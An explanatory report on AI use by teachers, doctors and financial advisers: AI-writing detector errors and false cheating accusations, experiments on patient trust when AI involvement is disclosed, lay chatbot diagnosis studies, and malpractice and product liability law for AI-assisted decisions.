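| 100 | 0.02% | 90 | 0.2 (0.2%) |

One hundred in 1,000 is a plausible figure for universities. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports data from Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check students' work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, 10% of the Australian submissions Turnitin processed contained more than 80% AI-written content. That estimate presumably comes from Turnitin's own detector, so it includes any errors the detector made.

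Even a low error rate adds up over a school year. If 2% of honest essays are falsely flagged, a pupil who writes ten has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a pupil's style changes little from one essay to the next. Fewer pupils would then be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged several times.

A teacher can improve on the detector by using evidence it lacks, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the pupil about the essay. If these conversations cleared 80% of the innocent pupils and only 20% of the guilty ones, the 108 flags in the example would lead to about 76 accusations, of which fewer than four would be false.

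A teacher's feeling that an essay sounds like AI is much weaker evidence. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had five admissions officers at an American public policy school judge up to 100 essays each, half of which a detector had classified as AI-written. The results imply that the officers suspected about 72% of the AI-written essays and 33% of the human ones. At those rates, if only 10% of the essays had been AI-written, about four in five of the suspected essays would have been written by humans.

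The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and the detector's classification. Applicants who lose marks this way are never told of the suspicion, so they cannot respond to it.

### How often detectors are wrong

Leading commercial detectors now rarely flag text written without AI. *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, from the University of Melbourne, gives a false-flag rate of 0.7% for Turnitin, based on 800,000 papers from before 2019. When Isley and colleagues checked applications from before ChatGPT's release, the detector GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants and Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3%. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts (0.02%).

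However, detectors that rarely flag honest work can miss a lot of AI writing. In the same test, Pangram labelled 26% to 45% of the AI-rewritten abstracts fully human, depending on the field. The miss rate also varied strongly with the model that did the rewriting, so a school cannot assume that a detector will work as well on future models.

Many students write an essay themselves and then ask AI to polish it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used published abstracts to test how detectors treat such writing. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a Gemini model improved the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. The researchers then ran AI-rewritten abstracts through a "humanizer", a tool designed to defeat detectors, and the two detectors flagged no more than about 4% of the results.

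If a school allows pupils to polish their English with AI, an accusation based on such a flag is false, even though the detector correctly identified that AI had changed the text. The figures are only a rough guide to what would happen in a school, because Karr and colleagues did not use student essays and their prompt allowed more than grammar corrections. But the figures suggest that a detector may be more likely to flag an honest student who polished her work with AI than a cheat who used a humanizer.

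### The dispute over non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that several detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors misclassified more than half of a set of essays from an English test for non-native speakers, but hardly any essays by American eighth-graders. The non-native writers tended to use simpler, more predictable wording, which the detectors apparently treated as a sign of AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

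Turnitin replied that it had found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. More recent evidence suggests the best detectors have improved. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-flag rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But these applicants wrote well enough to apply to a competitive master's programme, so the result may not hold for a 14-year-old who has just started learning English.

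Other detectors can be useless. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written before ChatGPT's release, and found false-flag rates from 0% to 100%. When human editors improved the manuscripts, the false-flag rate rose from 25% to 32% with the detector Fast-DetectGPT and fell from 17% to 8% with MAGE.

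The manuscripts came from an editing company that employs one of the authors. The test had no native writers for comparison and did not include Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram, so it provides little evidence about whether the detectors that schools buy are biased. It is better evidence that teachers should not rely on whichever free detector they find.

### Two universities that relied on detectors

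In autumn 2024, a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave a first-year student's history essay a zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%. The student, who is autistic and had written the essay with help from a university tutor, denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classed it as human-written. The university's academic integrity officer recorded a violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

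The professor then emailed the student to say he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to hold students responsible by default. The officer had recorded the violation as the professor's finding. The same officer rejected the student's appeal.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a New York trial court, the Supreme Court in Nassau County, annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear the student's record. The judge found that the professor's email had undermined the accusation and that the university had ignored the student's evidence and denied him an adviser. She also objected that the officer had ruled on an appeal against his own decision. She did not decide whether Turnitin's score was accurate. The ruling came 14 months after the accusation and required a lawsuit, which few students could afford in a dispute over a workshop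 and one essay.

Australian Catholic University had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, describes internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated", but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. The share of students who were innocent may be different, because an investigation can clear a guilty student or punish an innocent one.

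One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. Turnitin warns universities not to use its score as the only basis for acting against a student. The university said it immediately dismissed any case that had no other evidence, but documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicated that it regularly relied on the score alone. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

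Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a student in Houston won an appeal against an F given for alleged AI use. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* cites news reports of false accusations in schools as well as universities.

A falsely accused student, unlike most patients who receive a wrong diagnosis, knows about the mistake at once but has difficulty proving it. A biopsy can settle a false alarm on a scan, but no comparable test can establish who wrote an essay. Australian Catholic University asked some students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. An unfairly low mark or a badly planned lesson is even harder to challenge. The pupil may not know that AI was involved or may not want to quarrel with a teacher he will see the next day, and families rarely sue schools over poor teaching.

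## Surveys and experiments on what clients know and trust

A patient can question AI's role in a message only if someone has told her about it. Psychologists have tested the effect of knowing that AI was involved by showing people identical advice and changing only the stated author.

### Whether a doctor's name makes AI advice more believable

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two such experiments with 2,280 people. Everyone read the same four exchanges, on quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers told a third of them that a doctor had written the answers, a third that an AI had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had worked together. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician had edited it. The people who were told a doctor had written the answers were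 therefore in much the same position as a patient who receives an AI-drafted reply under her doctor's name.

In the first experiment, with 1,050 people, those who believed the advice came from a doctor rated it as more reliable than the AI group did, by 0.28 standard deviations. This is a small effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the doctor group would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. The second experiment, with 1,230 people chosen to represent the UK population, found the same pattern. It also found that people were less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

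Advice from "a doctor with AI" was trusted no more than advice from AI alone. The joint label restored none of the lost trust, which suggests that patients did not see a doctor's review as a guarantee. In these experiments, a doctor's name made AI-drafted advice more believable only when nobody mentioned the AI.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, also found that people trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. Without labels, people could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and the 98 participants who tried were right only 50% to 53% of the time. In the wider study of 300 people, participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and often said they would follow them. The study used an early model, and physicians rated only 56% of its answers as highly accurate.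 Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier for a layperson to spot.

Mentioning AI also changes what people think of the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults saw invented advertisements for family doctors that differed only in what they said about AI. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

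| What the advertisement said | Trustworthiness | Willingness to book an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.88 | 3.61 |
| The doctor uses AI for administration | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| The doctor uses AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| The doctor uses AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 |

People trusted the doctor somewhat less even when the AI was used for paperwork, and the loss of trust did not differ significantly among the three uses. However, people don't usually learn about a doctor's software from an advertisement, and they may react differently when they hear during a visit what the software does.

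Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye clinic. Participants rated their trust in the medical decisions, on a scale of 1 to 7, at 5.28 when the doctor used no AI, 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In a second experiment, with 570 people, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust from about 5.5 to 4.9 when the doctor looked at the scan and the AI's output together, but only to about 5.4 when the doctor formed a view first.

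Many participants wrote that they feared a wrong AI answer would bias the doctor, which is reasonable given the experiments with planted errors. But the order they preferred isn't clearly more accurate, since Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders.

These studies are all medical, and their results may not apply to investors or pupils. Schaffernak and colleagues deliberately described a doctor whom the patient had never met. A client who has had the same financial adviser for 20 years may care much less about the adviser's software. A pupil who distrusts AI feedback can't easily change teachers.

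### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Almost all of these results come from asking people about imaginary situations. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* points out that the evidence on whether people follow chatbot advice, and whether they seek care from doctors who use AI, is based largely on what people say they intend to do.

Trust and stated willingness to follow advice do not always change together. In the first German experiment, an AI-suggested diagnosis lowered trust but did not significantly affect willingness to follow the advice (5.42, compared with 5.55 without AI). In the second, it lowered both.

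As a small measure of behaviour, the 2024 experiments let participants save a link at the end to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who believed a doctor had written the answers, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those who believed AI had written them and 22.9% of those who believed a doctor had written them with AI. These differences are no larger than chance would produce, so people who said they trusted AI less were about as interested in using it. However, saving a link commits participants to nothing, unlike acting on medical advice by taking a tablet.

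*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an older experiment by Longoni and colleagues that found a larger effect on behaviour. The researchers offered people a free diagnosis of their stress levels. Forty percent signed up when a human would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although both groups read that the two were equally accurate. The computer replaced the clinician in that experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to a doctor who uses AI and stays in charge. The same article describes a more relevant experiment by Chen and Cui, in which 1,762 US adults reported the least trust in a doctor who used AI "extensively", but it measured only intentions.

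Real patients who learn that AI helped their doctor may therefore behave almost exactly as before, but none of these experiments tracked patients' behavior outside the study.

### What professionals tell their clients

In an Advisor360 survey reported by PLANADVISER, 79% of financial advisers would not start a conversation with clients about their use of AI, including 30% who would never mention it. The other 49% would presumably answer a client who asked, but clients would have to suspect that their adviser uses AI before they asked.

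The survey report suggests that some advisers see AI as "infrastructure—essential, but invisible", like the software that calculates a portfolio's returns. That description fits a tool that schedules meetings better than one that summarises a client's pension plan, because the client may know a fact about the plan that the summary got wrong. The report also suggests that advisers may avoid telling clients they use AI because doing so could raise questions about accuracy, privacy or the human touch.

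Comparable figures for doctors and teachers are hard to find. Surveys count the doctors and teachers who draft messages with AI, but not the patients and parents who know about it. Patients seem to want to be told, since Schaffernak and colleagues cite several studies in which patients expected doctors to disclose their use of AI and explain how it had contributed to a recommendation.

### The costs of telling and of not telling

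Leo Rydzewski, general counsel of the CFP Board, argues that transparency builds trust and that some clients may be pleased to hear that their adviser uses AI. The medical experiments suggest the opposite, at least when people see only a label saying that AI was used. They did not test a full explanation from someone the client already knows, which might well build more trust than a label. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a human and an AI together significantly more when assured that the human would always make the decision.

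Shekar and colleagues' results suggest that lower trust won't fall mainly on bad advice, where it would be useful, because people can't tell which advice is bad. Suppose 1,000 patients receive AI-assisted advice, which is wrong for 50 of them, and 80% would normally follow it. If disclosure lowers that to 70% for good and bad advice alike, five fewer patients follow bad advice and 95 fewer follow good advice. Disclosure then does more good than harm only if following bad advice hurts a patient more than 19 times as much as following good advice helps.

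The balance of benefit and harm is much better if disclosure leads people to check the advice. Suppose instead that one patient in five asks a pharmacist, and that most of these patients would not have asked without disclosure. If the pharmacist catches 80% of the bad advice and wrongly objects to 5% of the good, eight patients are spared bad advice and nine or ten are put off good advice. That is probably worthwhile, since a dangerous drug interaction usually does far more harm than a short delay in treatment.

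This suggests that what a professional says about the AI matters more than whether he mentions it. "This message was written with the help of AI" invites vague distrust, while "Software drafted this from your record, so please tell me if you have ever had kidney problems" asks the patient to check a fact she is well placed to know. The label experiments did not include a statement this specific.

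Doctors also have a commercial reason not to disclose that they use AI. If AI use is common but only a few doctors admit to it, those few look worse than colleagues who use the same software and say nothing. Judging by the advertisement study, they would lose bookings. A legal duty to disclose would at least remove that disadvantage.

### People who ask the AI themselves

Errors that reach people through a professional should be compared with the errors people would make using a chatbot on their own. The best-known evidence is a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that language models working alone in this study identified the right condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

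Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute the gap largely to the often incomplete or misleading information people gave the models. No full repeat with newer models seems to have appeared. A Chinese trial compared people using a language model with people using a search engine. It enrolled 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025, according to *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, but its results do not seem to be public.

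Hua and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026, though with scripted patients. One patient's first message said she was throwing up and that it was "maybe" food poisoning. She mentioned only later that she had diabetes and had skipped her insulin, which made a life-threatening complication possible. The first replies from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models all gave advice for an upset stomach, and none included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines. In 9 of 12 runs across four such cases, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

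A short instruction to ask first reduced that to 0 of 12. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start. The models were better at objecting to dangerous plans, such as going to sleep and waiting it out. They corrected eight of nine such plans without any special instruction, once the patient had stated them. Hua and colleagues wrote the four cases to expose this weakness and ran each only once per model and condition, so the counts demonstrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

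How a test presents its cases can also change how badly the AI seems to do. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care within a day or two, instead of an emergency department, for more than half of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) retested this kind of failure, also without human users, on GPT-5.2 and recent Claude and Gemini models, and attributed part of it to the format of the test.

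In a study by Breda and colleagues, 13,917 people used the Fitbit app to describe their symptoms to an AI built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 27.6% more accurate. In 517 cases where the user reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the AI's list of five possible diagnoses was more likely to include it than lists by clinicians who read the same conversation (odds ratio 2.56).

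Those clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the comparison leaves out much of what a doctor does. The researchers worked for Google and relied on users' self-reported diagnoses. They also measured whether the AI's list was right, whereas Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded, and someone can read a list of five that contains the right answer and still pick the wrong one.

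Bean's result only partly supports keeping professionals between AI and the public, though it is often taken as a case for doing so. The study compared a model given the whole case with people using the model, and neither figure shows how many cases a doctor would have got right. The result does suggest that a professional could help by drawing out the facts that matter and judging which part of the answer applies. Breda's interviews suggest that software can draw out some of these facts. A doctor who types a one-line summary into a chatbot between appointments may give it little more information than the patient would have.

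### Clients who arrive with AI advice

Patients also take chatbot answers to their doctors, and those the AI has misled arrive sure of a wrong diagnosis. The *Nature Medicine* study by Orson Xu's team, which Columbia DBMI describes, shows how convincing AI explanations might be to such patients. A dermatology AI's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those figures are percentage points from the same starting level, the explanations help laypeople on average as long as the AI is right more than about 62% of the time.

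Experienced primary care physicians in the study kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. But the physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. A patient who opens the appointment with "ChatGPT thinks it's melanoma" puts her doctor in roughly that position, though this is an inference, since the study tested people using the tool, not consultations. A doctor may also find a patient's chatbot easier to dismiss than his own software.

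Doctors are divided about patients' use of AI. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* surveyed 393 physicians, of whom 56.2% agreed that AI tools empower patients to make decisions about their health. Only 40.5% thought the tools were good for the doctor-patient relationship, and 29.2% disagreed. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators to Physician-Patient Communication in Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* distinguished patients who use AI to understand their condition from those who treat it as a substitute for clinical judgement.

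In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Korean psychiatrists described how their patients used AI. One patient brought summaries of his conversations with an AI and asked for the doctor's opinion, which made good use of a short appointment. Others checked the psychiatrist's advice against a chatbot or asked for drugs it had recommended. Trust sometimes grew when the chatbot's advice matched the psychiatrist's and suffered when it didn't.

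These are doctors' own accounts, and they do not establish how often doctors correct a patient's AI advice and how often they give way to it. There is some reason to expect doctors to give way, because refusing a request may lose them the patient. At Penda, patients who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to go elsewhere. Sometimes the chatbot is right and the doctor is wrong, and giving way is then the better outcome. There is even less evidence on how financial advisers and teachers respond to clients who bring them chatbot advice.

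*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends that clinicians treat AI material as part of the patient's history. It advises them to ask what the patient typed, read the complete answer, and find out what convinced or worried her and whether she has already acted on it. The advice is untested, but asking for the prompt makes sense because the models' answers depend heavily on it. A doctor who sees that his patient wrote "maybe food poisoning" and didn't mention that she takes insulin can tell why the chatbot recommended toast and rice.

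## Liability law and what court records show

A patient injured by an AI error that her doctor failed to catch can sue him. To win, she generally has to prove that he owed her a duty of care, that he fell below the standard the law requires, and that this caused her injury. A malpractice insurer usually pays the compensation, or the hospital does, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. The doctor seldom pays it himself. The patient may also sue the hospital for its own mistakes, or the company that made the software.

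The *standard of care* is the level of skill and caution by which a court judges whether a professional was negligent. A doctor's decision can turn out badly and still meet the standard if a competent doctor might have made it. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. US courts traditionally relied on customary practice too, though some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done.

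### One case in four versions

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The recommendation may be right or wrong for her, and her doctor may follow it or reject it.

| | The AI's advice is right | The AI's advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | No injury, so no claim | Injury; the doctor is exposed if the AI's advice departed from usual practice |
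| The doctor rejects it | Injury; the doctor is exposed if his own choice departed from usual practice | No injury, so no claim |

If a patient is injured, the doctor's liability depends on whether he gave her the usual treatment. He is exposed to liability if the AI wrongly recommends five times the usual dose and he gives it, but probably not if it wrongly recommends the usual dose and he gives that. He is probably also safe if the AI rightly recommends the high dose and he gives the usual one, even though she would have done better on the AI's advice.

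Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) concluded in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that the law gives doctors an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Much of the later research builds on this paper. Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, quotes their view that the "safest" use, legally, is as "a confirmatory tool".

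That incentive could hurt patients. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual dose that would injure five of 100 women, while the usual dose would injure ten. Each of the five could argue that her doctor departed from normal practice, but none of the ten would have a good case against a doctor who ignored the AI. Price and colleagues expected the problem to ease if using AI became part of the standard of care, but they wrote when there was almost no case law on medical AI.

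### Whether it is negligent to reject a better machine's advice

Some scholars have argued that once a machine clearly diagnoses better than doctors, malpractice law will require doctors to use it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law better average accuracy is not enough to create such a duty.

One of Berz's reasons is that an AI's average performance is a poor guide to how it will do in a particular case. An AI may beat most doctors and still do badly with kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. Requiring doctors to follow it could then help most patients but harm a minority. Another reason is that doctors can't judge the software for themselves. A doctor who prescribes a licensed drug can rely on the trials behind it, but she thinks the approval marks on medical AI give much weaker assurance.

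She would impose a duty only if regulators had approved the tool, the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation, and the tool was endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the English health service. A doctor who then rejected the advice would need a reason beyond general unease about computers, such as evidence that the tool works poorly for patients like his.

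Following an AI tool's advice can also be negligent. Berz imagines a tool that fails to flag a brain tumour, so the doctor investigates no further. If NICE has endorsed the tool, the doctor has a good defence. That defence is weaker if the doctor used the tool on a type of patient it was not designed for, or ordered no other test even though the patient's symptoms pointed to a tumour.

English law holds every doctor to the standard of an ordinarily competent one, so a weak doctor should not gain extra freedom to ignore good advice. This casts doubt on Berz's claim that a patient would have to show that the AI was better than her particular doctor, not just better than the average one. Berz also requires the doctor to understand the recommendation, which assumes that explanations help doctors judge it. But in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw an AI's reasoning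 repeated its errors about as often as those who saw little or none.

Berz's article does not cover generative models such as ChatGPT. If her conditions applied to them, a doctor who consulted a general chatbot would have no duty to follow it, because no medical body would have endorsed it for that purpose. The doctor could still be negligent for trusting it.

A patient who proves negligence may still lose on causation, because she must show that different treatment would probably have spared her the injury. In the chemotherapy example, the usual dose injured ten women, and the AI's dose would have spared about half of them, which is just short of the "more likely than not" standard.

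Records can decide such a case, because English courts may draw conclusions against a party who had a duty to keep evidence and did not. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the court treated a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required. Berz thinks judges could reason the same way about a hospital that kept no record of what its AI recommended or why the doctor disagreed. A short note of the reason for overriding an alert would therefore protect a careful doctor, and not having one could count against them.

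### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

When a malpractice case reaches trial in the United States, lay jurors usually decide whether the doctor was negligent. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested whether jurors would reason as Price and colleagues predicted. They gave each of about 2,000 US adults one version of the chemotherapy case, in which an approved AI system recommended either the usual dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less risk of liability.

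Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added participants in Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers recruited doctors as well as members of the public. The table shows the average ratings.

| AI's advice and doctor's choice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
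|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The last row, where the doctor gave the normal dose against the AI's advice, is lower than the row above it in three of the four groups. If only usual practice mattered, it would be clearly higher. The difference was statistically significant only among US adults in 2020, who thought better of the doctor who had followed the AI. So sticking to the usual dose against an AI's advice gives a doctor little or no protection with jurors, and the law may discourage useful departures from custom less than Price and colleagues feared.

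Doctors fared worst when they gave an unusual dose after the AI had recommended the usual one. Among US adults, the penalty for doing so fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, perhaps because attitudes to AI changed or because the two samples differed.

These ratings differ from a jury's verdict because participants heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with one another. An average of 5 also does not show how many would have found the doctor liable. The German doctors all came from four academic hospitals. Both studies described an AI that the hospital used routinely, and jurors might be harsher on a doctor who had asked a chatbot on his own phone.

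Radiologists take a larger risk when they disagree with AI, because a scan leaves a record of what they missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, said that missing an abnormality the AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing one without AI.

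Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected jurors' judgments. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the results, published in March 2026. The 282 mock jurors read about a patient who suffered brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in his duty when he looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning. That fell to 53% when he looked at it both before and after the warning. If the groups were about equal in size, sampling error means the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 11 to 33 points.

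The second reading did not help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times, but jurors seem to have treated it as a sign of care. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists judge a scan before they see the AI's result. Berger and colleagues recommend this practice for accuracy, though it takes more time.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that liability discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. This could lead to many unnecessary tests. Suppose an AI flags 90% of breast cancers and 9% of healthy scans, and one woman in 100 has cancer. Among 1,000 women, it will flag nine cancers and 89 healthy scans. A radiologist who is afraid to overrule the AI will call back all 98 women for further tests. In the team's earlier work, jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates, so a radiologist who can show how often a system raises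 false alarms may have less reason to fear overruling it.

### When the doctor's role protects the developer

A patient might prefer to sue the company that made the AI, but in the United States the *learned intermediary doctrine* may block her claim. Under this rule, a maker of drugs or medical devices meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. According to Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), the rule exists because a doctor can weigh a drug's risks, knows the patient and is best placed to advise her.

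*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) distinguishes AI that assists a clinician from AI that advises patients directly. If software in a hospital's records system fails to flag a dangerous combination of drugs, a doctor stands between the software and the patient, so the developer may be able to use the learned intermediary doctrine as a defence. If the patient asks a chatbot about the same two drugs, there is no intermediary and the chatbot's developer loses that defence, though courts have not settled what kind of claim the patient can bring.

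Suppose a developer knows that its software often overlooks kidney disease. If it says so clearly in the material it gives doctors, and a doctor forgets, the patient would probably have to bring any failure-to-warn claim against the doctor. If it hides the problem, the doctrine does not protect the developer, which has warned nobody. The doctrine covers only failures to warn, so a patient could still try to argue that the software's design was defective, although US courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product.

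The analogy with drugs is weakest where the doctor cannot use the warning. If a drug label says that a medicine is dangerous for people with kidney disease, a doctor can check whether the patient has it, but a warning that a language model "may make mistakes" does not help the doctor identify which sentence to doubt. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that when a model produces fluent but invented evidence, the doctor is less able than the developer to detect it, which reverses the doctrine's main assumption. Winston & Strawn suggests instead that AI could strengthen the doctrine, since a doctor with AI is better informed than one without.

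Etkin and Joralemon think the more urgent risk for doctors is a duty to ask patients about chatbots. They cite a survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. Doctors must already ask what a patient is taking, but they may not hear about a tablet she stopped on a chatbot's advice. In the American Medical Association's survey, 29% of doctors said no patient had ever told them about using AI. No court seems to have ruled that a prudent doctor would have asked, but if one did, a doctor could be liable for harm that began with an AI he had never used.

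### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union is about to make developers easier to sue. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

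The directive also differs from the US doctrine in how it treats the professional between the developer and the patient. If a defect and a doctor's carelessness together cause an injury, the developer is still fully liable to the patient, though it may be able to recover part of the compensation from the doctor or hospital.

It will still be hard to say when an AI is defective. A system that is wrong in 2% of cases may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, and a patient harmed by one of those errors would then have no claim. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and private data, but not purely financial loss. An investor who loses savings through an adviser's faulty AI summary cannot claim under it, and neither can a pupil given an unfair mark.

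Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by the same date. Patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait, because a directive does not normally bind private companies until it becomes national law. *Beyond Automation* (2026) makes the same point about national implementation and stresses that a claim over a defective product is separate from one over a professional's negligence. The EU also proposed a directive to help people sue over careless use of AI, but has withdrawn it.

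### Whether the blame falls on the person with least control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and its makers as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) apply a related idea to doctors in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate diagnostic AI, tells its doctors they only need to check the output, and gives each of them more patients because checking is quick. The doctors soon approve nearly everything. When the AI makes a mistake, the doctor's signature is on the decision, although the clinic set the pace and the developer built the software.

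Contracts can also shift responsibility from a developer to the users of its software. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a case about heart-screening software that did not involve AI. The licence gave the clinic final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, and the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters. The law firm suggests that AI companies make similarly clear that their tools do not replace a doctor's judgement. A developer can easily add such a statement, but it does not give doctors any more time to check the tool's output.

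The main argument for holding professionals liable is that they choose to use AI. A financial adviser who runs her own practice decides which software to buy, and a doctor chooses whether to open a chatbot between appointments. Clients pay both for their judgement, and professionals who could blame the software would have less reason to check it. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* warns that providers who "rubber stamp" AI assessments risk being found negligent, and such a finding seems justified.

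The reply is convincing for the adviser with her own practice, but much less so for a doctor whose hospital has put AI into the records system and filled his day with appointments. Courts can take such differences into account. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

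Negligence law also limits unfair blame, because courts compare a doctor's conduct with what a reasonable doctor would have done. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each error in the AI's drafts. A doctor sued over a similar error could argue that most of his colleagues would have missed it too. A court could still reject that argument if it decided that sending a draft without checking it is unreasonable, however many doctors do so.

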